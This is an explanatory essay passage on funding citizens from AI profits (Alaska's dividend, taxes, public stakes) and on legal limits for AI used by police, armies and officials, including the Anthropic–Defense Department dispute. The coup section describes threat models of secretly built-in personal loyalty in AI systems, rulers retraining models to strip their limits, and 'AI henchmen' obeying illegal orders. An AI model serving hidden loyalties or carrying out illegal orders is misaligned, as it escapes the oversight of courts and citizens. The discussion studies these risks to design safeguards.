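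Bill Wielechowski, the senator who had sued, complained in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required payment. They soon did, and they now choose the amount during budget negotiations (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). In 2025 they paid $1,000, when the old formula would have given about $3,800.

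| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | none |
| 2022 | $3,284 | about $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend* and the Peninsula Clarion's *State announces $1,700 PFD*. *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. The legislature approved the same amount in 2026 and added $200 because war with Iran had raised oil prices.

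The fund has done well. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) puts it at $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, or about $124,000 for each resident. About four-fifths of this was protected principal, and legislators could spend the rest by an ordinary vote. They also didn't make the $1.5 billion transfer needed for the principal to keep up with inflation that year, so the constitutional protection is less complete than it looks.

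The dividend shrank partly because the state began to need the fund to pay for public services. Since 2018, a yearly withdrawal from the fund has paid for both services and dividends, so dividends have competed with schools and police for the same money. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* calls this withdrawal Alaska's largest source of general-purpose revenue. In 2026 the House voted for payments of about $1,500 each, according to budget tables from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division, but the final budget provided $674 million, about a sixth of the year's $4 billion withdrawal, for payments of $1,000.

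Voters tried to defend their dividend. In 1999, 83% of them rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's income on government. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. But when Dunleavy tried to pay for it by cutting funding for the state university and other services, he provoked a campaign to recall him. Residents received $1,606 in 2019 instead of the $3,000 he wanted. Many people who wanted a larger dividend also wanted to keep the services, and few of them wanted to bring back the state income tax, which Alaska had abolished in 1980.

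This left the poorest people to bear much of the burden. Taking $2,000 from every dividend costs a fisherman's child as much as an oil executive, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the executive.

### Norway saves without sending anyone a cheque

Norway's fund pays no dividends to individuals. It holds roughly $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and the money reaches people through pensions, hospitals and other public spending. Under a 2001 rule, the government should spend no more from the fund than its expected real return, which the government currently estimates at 3% a year, though it may spend more in a recession and less in a boom.

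No court enforces this rule. It has lasted because the main parties accept it, and during the pandemic the government went above 3% without abandoning it. Norwegians have protected a much larger fund than Alaska's although none of them gets a cheque, which suggests that people don't need a personal dividend to defend shared savings.

Norway also still relies on its taxpayers, since withdrawals from its fund cover only about a quarter of the government's budget. Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and its fund provides most of the general revenue that legislators can freely spend. A government funded mainly by AI profits would resemble Alaska more than Norway in this respect.

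### What governments would lose if wages shrank

In the year to September 2025, the US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, including $1.7 trillion from payroll taxes and $2.7 trillion from individual income tax. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, but wages make up roughly two-thirds of declared income. If wages also account for two-thirds of the income tax, taxes on work raised about $3.5 trillion, or 67% of federal revenue.

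Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to 30% while GDP stays at $30 trillion and average tax rates don't change. For simplicity, the calculation counts all other income as capital income.

| | Labour gets 60% | Labour gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | $18 trillion | $9 trillion |
| Federal tax on it, at about 19.5% | $3.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Income from capital | $12 trillion | $21 trillion |
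| Federal tax on it, at about 11% | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Total | $4.9 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

The government loses half of its revenue from taxes on work, but recovers more than half of that loss from taxes on capital. The net loss is about $0.8 trillion, or 15% of federal revenue, at a time when many more people would need help. The loss would be larger if companies moved their profits abroad. Economic growth could reduce or eliminate it. If GDP doubled while labour's share halved, for example, wages would bring in as much tax revenue as before.

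Governments could not make up the difference by taxing the remaining workers more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on work can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut back their work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, 26% when they receive 30%, and less than 10% when they receive 10%. All American taxes now total about 25% of GDP. If workers received 30% of income, even an 87% tax on wages would barely raise that much.

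### From taxing work to taxing consumption and capital

Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to rely more on taxing consumption as wages decline. People who live on wages and people who live on investments both pay this tax when they spend. A constant tax rate also gives no one a reason to spend now instead of saving. A 25% tax on purchases turns $100 of income into $80 of goods, whether the money comes from wages or existing wealth. It therefore has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth.

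Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. High rates encourage evasion, and a billionaire who spends little of his fortune may pay little tax for decades. If consumption taxes could not raise enough, Korinek and Lockwood would also tax income from capital, though this discourages investment. They would tax monopoly profits and land more readily, because the government can take part of the gain without reducing the supply of land or making the monopoly unprofitable.

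In a later stage, AI systems might use most resources for purposes that no human pays for, which a consumption tax would not cover. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. If that capital grew by 10% a year before tax, it would still grow by 6% after a 4% tax.

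The framework explains what a government should do if it wants everyone to be well off, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might not want that. A consumption tax would not make it need them again, because people living on state payments would have no money of their own to withhold. Someone who received $20,000 a year from the state and spent it all under a 25% tax would pay $4,000 in tax, but that money would have come from the state.

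Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change to the creation of the welfare state, the income tax and value added tax, each of which followed a major shift in the economy. The comparison suggests that governments can invent new taxes, but it is less encouraging about who would benefit, because governments built those earlier systems while they still needed workers and, in wartime, soldiers.

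### Taxes on AI use

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that AI companies use to measure and bill for what their models process. Irwin and colleagues' proposed surcharge is a token tax. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Korinek and Lockwood also favour such taxes, provided that businesses do not pay them on AI they use to produce something else. A tax on every business use would raise costs at each stage of production and discourage companies from adopting useful technology.

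Under this exemption, a firm that replaced its accountants with AI would owe no tax on the tokens used to do their work. The revenue would also be small at first. If Americans spent $100 billion a year on AI services for personal use, a 10% tax would raise $10 billion, or about 0.2% of federal revenue.

Companies would have a reason to under-report their tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud provider that runs a model to check the company's count, charge a standard amount if it can't, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. But some companies, such as Google, run models in their own data centres, so they would be checking their own counts. A person who ran a free model on a home computer might not appear in anyone's records.

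Governments could instead tax robots or the chips that run AI. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save this for the later stage, because it discourages investment. But they cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that such a tax can be worthwhile earlier if it steers companies towards tools that make workers more productive. The tax would then help preserve people's bargaining power as well as raise money, at least until machines became so much better than people that no reasonable tax could offset their advantage.

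### Public stakes in AI companies

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would earn more if AI transformed the economy than if it didn't. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, since the shares would pay most when wages had fallen furthest. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, suggests a fund that would own part of highly automated companies and be required to pay a set percentage directly to citizens.

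In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses using AI, and could pay the returns to citizens, including those who own no shares. The proposal left open how much AI companies should contribute, which is the part that could cost OpenAI the most.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies hand over between 1% and 5% of their shares if they receive major research grants, computing power or contracts from the government. The public would get something back for its support, and a company that wanted to keep all its shares could refuse that support.

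Stakes of this size would not replace wages. A 5% stake in ten companies worth $1 trillion each would total $500 billion. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $59 annually. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would require a fund of about $8.5 trillion. Syed and colleagues would add money from a tax on automation, but they would also divide the fund's returns among dividends, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. Alaska's dividend shrank as it competed with other uses of the money in much the same way.

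Governments can also become shareholders without giving citizens anything directly. In August 2025 the United States took a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. Any profit goes to the government, which also regulates the company and buys chips. A government that owned part of every large AI company would lose money by regulating them strictly.

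### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative in which an AI company signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Signing early would cost the company little, because such profits would still seem unlikely.

In one illustration, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. World output is about $115 trillion, so payments would begin at a profit of $115 billion. Only a handful of companies have ever earned that much in a year. A company that earned 2% of world output, or $2.3 trillion, would give away about $240 billion, which is about a tenth of its profit and about $29 for each person in the world.

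The promise would also have to stay in force until the profits arrived. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, while it was still losing money, it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company's shares. The non-profit gained a valuable asset but gave up its claim to nearly everything above the cap. A windfall clause would need someone outside the company with both the right and the motive to enforce it in court, and it is unclear who that would be when the beneficiary is the whole world.

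### Whether a dividend gives citizens power

Supporters of broad ownership expect the people who benefit from it to defend it. Alaska's politicians had this in mind when they introduced the oil dividend, which more than 600,000 of the state's roughly 740,000 residents now receive. If most voters got a yearly payment from AI companies, a politician who tried to give those profits to a few donors would have to take money from them.

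Critics reply that AI revenue is the kind of unearned income that has weakened accountability elsewhere, and that sending some of it to citizens doesn't change its source. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax partly to keep citizens from losing influence, but the tax would produce this kind of revenue.

Alaska gives some support to both sides. Oil money corrupted its politics. In 2006 executives of VECO, an oil services company, bribed state legislators who were deciding how heavily to tax oil. But federal prosecutors won convictions against several of the people involved, and in 2007 the legislature passed a higher tax. Although Alaska had almost no direct taxes on its residents, its politicians still feared losing elections. The state was also subject to federal courts and police that did not depend on its oil. A national government funded by AI would have no such outside authority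 above it.

In 50 years, nobody has persuaded Alaskans to let the state spend the fund's principal, but every year since 2016 their politicians have paid a smaller dividend than the formula requires. Voters can punish a governor for a cut, but it is hard to punish every legislator who preferred to spend the money on services such as schools.

A dividend also cannot replace the power to strike, because an Alaskan who refused it in protest would only save the state $1,000. Authoritarian governments can pay dividends too. When Iran cut fuel subsidies in 2010, it began paying nearly every household a monthly sum for each member. The government left the amount unchanged for years while inflation eroded most of its value, and Iranians could not vote out the supreme leader.

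Shared ownership might lead voters to side with AI companies. If citizens depended on income from AI profits, a safety rule that halved those profits would halve that income, and executives could campaign against the rule on the public's behalf. Alaska has partly avoided this problem because its fund invests around the world. In the year to June 2026, the fund earned $10.1 billion, while new mineral royalties added only $535 million. A diversified fund would give people less reason to protect AI companies, but also a smaller share of AI's gains.

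### Ways to protect the payments

Alaska could write the dividend into its constitution, which already protects the fund's principal. Dunleavy proposed this but never won the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to put it to the voters. If the amendment guaranteed only "a dividend," the state could comply by paying one dollar, but a fixed formula could force it to close schools after a bad year.

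Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, which would leave judges to decide how much was enough. Courts have sometimes enforced such duties. Kansas's constitution requires suitable funding for schools, and after its supreme court threatened to close them in 2016, the legislature eventually provided hundreds of millions of dollars more. But Kansas legislators also faced angry parents, whose votes they still needed.

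Independent trustees could keep politicians from spending a fund too quickly. Alaska's trustees choose its investments, but the governor appoints them and they do not set the dividend. In 2021 they dismissed the fund's chief executive, who had opposed withdrawing more than the law allowed. Legislators suspected that the governor had ordered the dismissal, but investigators they hired found no proof. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reports that her successor, Deven Mitchell, wants to merge the fund's two accounts into a single endowment. Combined with a firm limit on withdrawals, this would preserve more of the fund for future residents, but it would not guarantee anyone a dividend. If trustees could set the dividend, politicians would find it harder to pressure them, but citizens would find it harder to remove them.

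Individually owned shares avoid the yearly vote. A 2025 law gives $1,000 to each American child born between 2025 and 2028, in an account that invests in American shares and allows no withdrawals until the child turns 18. Larger accounts of this kind could give everyone some income from AI. But poor people may have to sell their shares. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many sold theirs cheaply to investors who used them to gain control of companies.

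Alaska also has a precedent for giving people a stake they cannot easily sell. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims partly by creating corporations and giving most Native people alive at the time 100 shares in one. Owners can leave the shares to their children but generally cannot sell them unless the corporation's shareholders vote to allow it, and the corporations remain in Native hands. This rule keeps people from losing their stake in a bad year, but it also keeps them from using it in an emergency.

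Owning shares would not necessarily give citizens control of the companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Citizens would need shares with full voting rights and some way to vote together.

The main advantage of individual shares is that they are harder for a government to take away than a dividend. Alaska's politicians could cut the dividend simply by budgeting less for it. Taking shares from millions of people would require a new tax or an open seizure, which the owners could fight in court and at the next election. Their protection would then depend on whether officials obeyed the courts and accepted the election result.

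## Legal limits on automated police, armies and officials

A president who ignores a court ruling or an election result still needs police officers to make arrests and soldiers to guard buildings. If enough of them refuse, his orders have little effect. AI could do much of this work, and nobody can count on it to refuse unless its makers designed it to. Several researchers have therefore proposed legal limits on how governments use AI. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over limits that the company had written into its contracts.

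### Why rulers need willing subordinates

David Hume argued in 1741 that even a tyrant depends on consent. A Roman emperor could drive unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to persuade his own guards, because he had no one else who could force them to obey. Modern soldiers obey partly because they expect their comrades to, so discipline can collapse within hours once they doubt this.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This figure probably compares odds, not probabilities. If a campaign had a 30% chance of success without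 defections, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to about 95%. The effect is hard to measure because soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

Doubt about whether its forces will obey can restrain a government, as events in Leipzig, East Germany, showed in the autumn of 1989. People there marched for political reform after Monday prayers at St Nicholas's Church. East Germany's leaders had openly supported the Chinese government's massacre of protesters in Beijing that June. On 6 October, a local newspaper printed a letter from a factory militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen for the march on 9 October.

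About 70,000 people marched, far more than the authorities had expected. Some militiamen had not reported for duty. Three local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other men in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city centre. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party leader in Leipzig, telephoned Berlin for instructions but did not get a decision in time. As the crowd approached, the local commanders told their forces to hold back unless attacked, and nobody fired a shot. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost office nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened in November.

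Refusal was only one reason for this outcome. The crowd was also very large, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. But Hackenberg had to decide without knowing how many of his men would obey. This kind of doubt raises p, the chance that a revolt succeeds, in the earlier inequality.

Rulers can overcome a refusal by finding other people to carry out the order. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The army replaced him, and his troops entered the city. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had long kept most of the country's Shia majority out of its security forces and recruited Sunnis from abroad. When mass protests began in 2011, those forces stayed loyal, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support them.

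### How AI could remove the need for their consent

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power. Past coups needed soldiers to take part or at least stand aside, and officials to keep the government running afterwards. If AI systems could replace these people, their refusal to cooperate would no longer do much to stop a coup.

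The replacements might also be loyal to one person. A head of state could demand military systems that follow even his illegal orders. A company executive could secretly build personal loyalty into systems that the government later bought, and even the officials using those systems would not know about it.

The report's other concern is exclusive access to the strongest models. A few people who controlled them might have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists and engineers, while their opponents relied on human staff or weaker AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson distinguishes a coup by such a group from the slow loss of citizens' influence, and worries more about a coup because it would leave power in fewer hands.

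No government can yet do without human soldiers and officials. But the US Defense Department's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems, according to *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*. The people who supplied and maintained a robot army could still go on strike, but there would be fewer of them than soldiers in a human army, and a ruler could choose them more carefully.

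Replacing people with AI also reduces the number of independent judgements about an order. Suppose a ruler's illegal order requires 200 officers, each with a 1% chance of refusing and telling the public. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Two hundred copies of one AI model would probably all respond alike. If they all obeyed, nobody would expose the order. If they all refused, the ruler would have no copy that would carry it out, so AI could in principle restrain him better than people do, but he would then have a strong reason to change the model.

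Keeping a person in charge of each decision may not help much. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Israel and China, and found that human oversight often failed because the people using the systems did not follow the rules for checking them. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed this account.

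### Whether AI should refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents be designed to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their users tell them to break it. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users but willing to break the law, and they are especially concerned about henchmen working for governments. Under their proposal, the law could place duties on an AI agent without giving it the rights of a person.

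Soldiers already have a duty to refuse some orders. In 1956 Israeli border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. Officers in nearby villages had received the same order to shoot but let people through. An Israeli court later held that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly illegal that a "black flag" flies over it. A law-following AI should be able to recognise an order like that.

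The legality of many orders is harder to judge. In June 2025 President Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard, against the governor's wishes, and sent them to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. A federal judge ruled on 12 June that this was illegal. An appeals court suspended his ruling the same day, and a week later it held that Trump had probably acted lawfully. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him use the same law to deploy the Guard in Illinois. An AI system that received the June order would have had to predict the rulings of judges who disagreed with each other.

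One approach is to refuse more readily when a mistake would do more harm. Let q be the chance that an order is illegal, H the harm done by carrying out an illegal order, and K the harm done by refusing a lawful one. The AI should then refuse if

q > K / (H + K)

If firing on a crowd illegally would be nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing to fire, the AI should refuse once the chance of illegality exceeds 10%. For an order to move office equipment, where the two mistakes might be equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. This rule is a simplification and does not come from O'Keefe and colleagues. Someone would still have to estimate the chance that an order is illegal and the harm of each mistake.

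If the president's lawyers made those estimates, the AI would restrain him very little. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive-branch employees to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved interrogation methods that most experts considered torture, and the department withdrew their main opinion two years later. If the developer made the estimates, a private company would be deciding what the government may do. Courts have a better claim to decide, but they usually rule after somebody has acted. As a reasonable compromise, the AI could treat court rulings as binding, accept the government's view on open questions when a mistake could be reversed, and otherwise wait for a judge.

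Even an AI that always obeyed the law would not stop a ruler who could change the law. In 1933 Germany's parliament passed an Enabling Act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Leipzig march was illegal because the authorities had not approved it, so a law-following AI in command of the police might have dispersed the crowd. Some of the militiamen who stayed away did so because they thought the order was wrong, regardless of the law. Designers could also give AI moral limits, but they would have to decide whose morals to use.

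### Sharing control of government AI

A ruler who can secretly retrain a law-following AI system can remove its limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several people to share control of military and government AI, so that no single official can change whom it obeys. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. Sharing control of AI among officials whom the president can dismiss would be a similarly weak check on him. Changes to the instructions of police or military AI could instead require approval from a judge or a legislative committee.

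Logs would let people outside the executive see what it had asked its AI systems to do. They would matter most for centralised systems run by security and military institutions, which Sania and colleagues found often escaped formal oversight. But secret oversight has failed before. A special American court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's collection of records of nearly all domestic phone calls. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, an ordinary appeals court heard a challenge and ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Judges who read logs would therefore need to hear from someone arguing against the government.

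The executive should not control the logs either. Senate staff investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners worked on a computer network that the CIA had set up, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched it.

Courts and legislatures also need their own AI to read such logs and keep pace with the executive. If a ministry can draft 500 complicated regulations in a week, a committee with a dozen human researchers cannot examine them properly. Legislators could use AI to find the few that deserve attention, and judges could use it to check the government's claims. Judges would still have to hear both sides, which limits how much AI can shorten the process.

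Courts and legislatures would need access to AI that is independent of the executive as well as equal to it. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, agreed with Anthropic to supply Claude to all three branches. In February 2026 the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform within hours of an order from the president. A court or legislature that relied on the executive to buy its AI could lose access when it most needed it, during a confrontation with the president.

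### The terms Anthropic and the Defense Department wanted

The February order arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

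That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human involvement, and that existing law did not anticipate how AI could be used to monitor Americans. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas".

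According to WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials objected to having a supplier set the rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, claimed Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call for permission if it needed an exception.

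### What the government did

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

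Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract: "we are very close here".

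### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law she considered covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

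The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that this law did not require a bad motive. It was enough that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, but the court thought the company could still influence it through training and updates.

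Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of danger this law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning could be a serious obstacle to law-following AI. A company that trained its model to refuse illegal orders would also be designing it to refuse some military tasks. If the department considered those tasks lawful, it might call the company a supply chain risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders.

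The appeals court took 200 days to decide the case, even though it had agreed to hurry. The department had given its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Equal access to AI might have helped the judges work faster, but an earlier suspension would have done more to keep the government from acting before they ruled.

### Where the dispute stands

The appeals court's ruling lets the Defense Department keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to finishing Claude's removal from its classified work.

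On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). By 18 November the government had asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

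Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Michael still called Anthropic "definitely" a supply chain risk and said the company would not allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two described in the California ruling.

### Whether a company should set the limits

The government's supporters argue that voters elect a president and Congress to decide how the military fights, and did not elect Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. A company with worse judgement than Anthropic could also keep such control. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite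 service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would not want Musk to have that much influence over a war.

But refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is different from governing. The department could buy AI elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic had a veto. For the same reason, a single company's refusal protects citizens very little, just as General Xu's refusal did not protect the protesters in Beijing. If every leading developer refused, citizens would be better protected, but the government's argument would also be stronger.

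Anthropic's supporters can also point to gaps in the law. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not. AI could combine such purchases into detailed records of millions of people. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal therefore depends on whether buying and combining this data legally counts as surveillance.

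The limits on autonomous weapons are also weaker than his statement suggests. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

Both sides have a good case for legislation. A company can abandon its own policy when a contract becomes valuable enough, while a statute would bind every supplier and the department too. Until Congress acts, companies should remain free to refuse and the government to buy from somebody else. Hegseth went well beyond buying from somebody else when he tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Other companies might now accept terms they think dangerous for fear of similar treatment.

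### A state too weak to govern

Too many limits could leave the state too weak. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one that can't keep order. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials enough surveillance and control to dominate everyone else, or by giving companies and other private groups so much power that people no longer relied on the state or obeyed it.

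Simple automation has already overwhelmed a public institution. When American regulators asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, they received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million generated by one college student. AI can write fake comments that are much harder to recognise, and can also produce huge numbers of lawsuits, tax schemes and benefit claims. If a tax office needed a judge's approval for every use of AI, it could not keep up with companies that can use AI without approval.

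A weak state would also make it harder for citizens to control the owners of AI. They could win an election and pass a tax on AI profits, but their government might be unable to collect it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier therefore want governments to adopt AI with safeguards rather than avoid it. The strictest limits should apply to systems that can arrest, spy on or kill people. An office that uses AI to find unpaid tax or process pensions needs more freedom, provided people can appeal to a human official who can overrule the machine.
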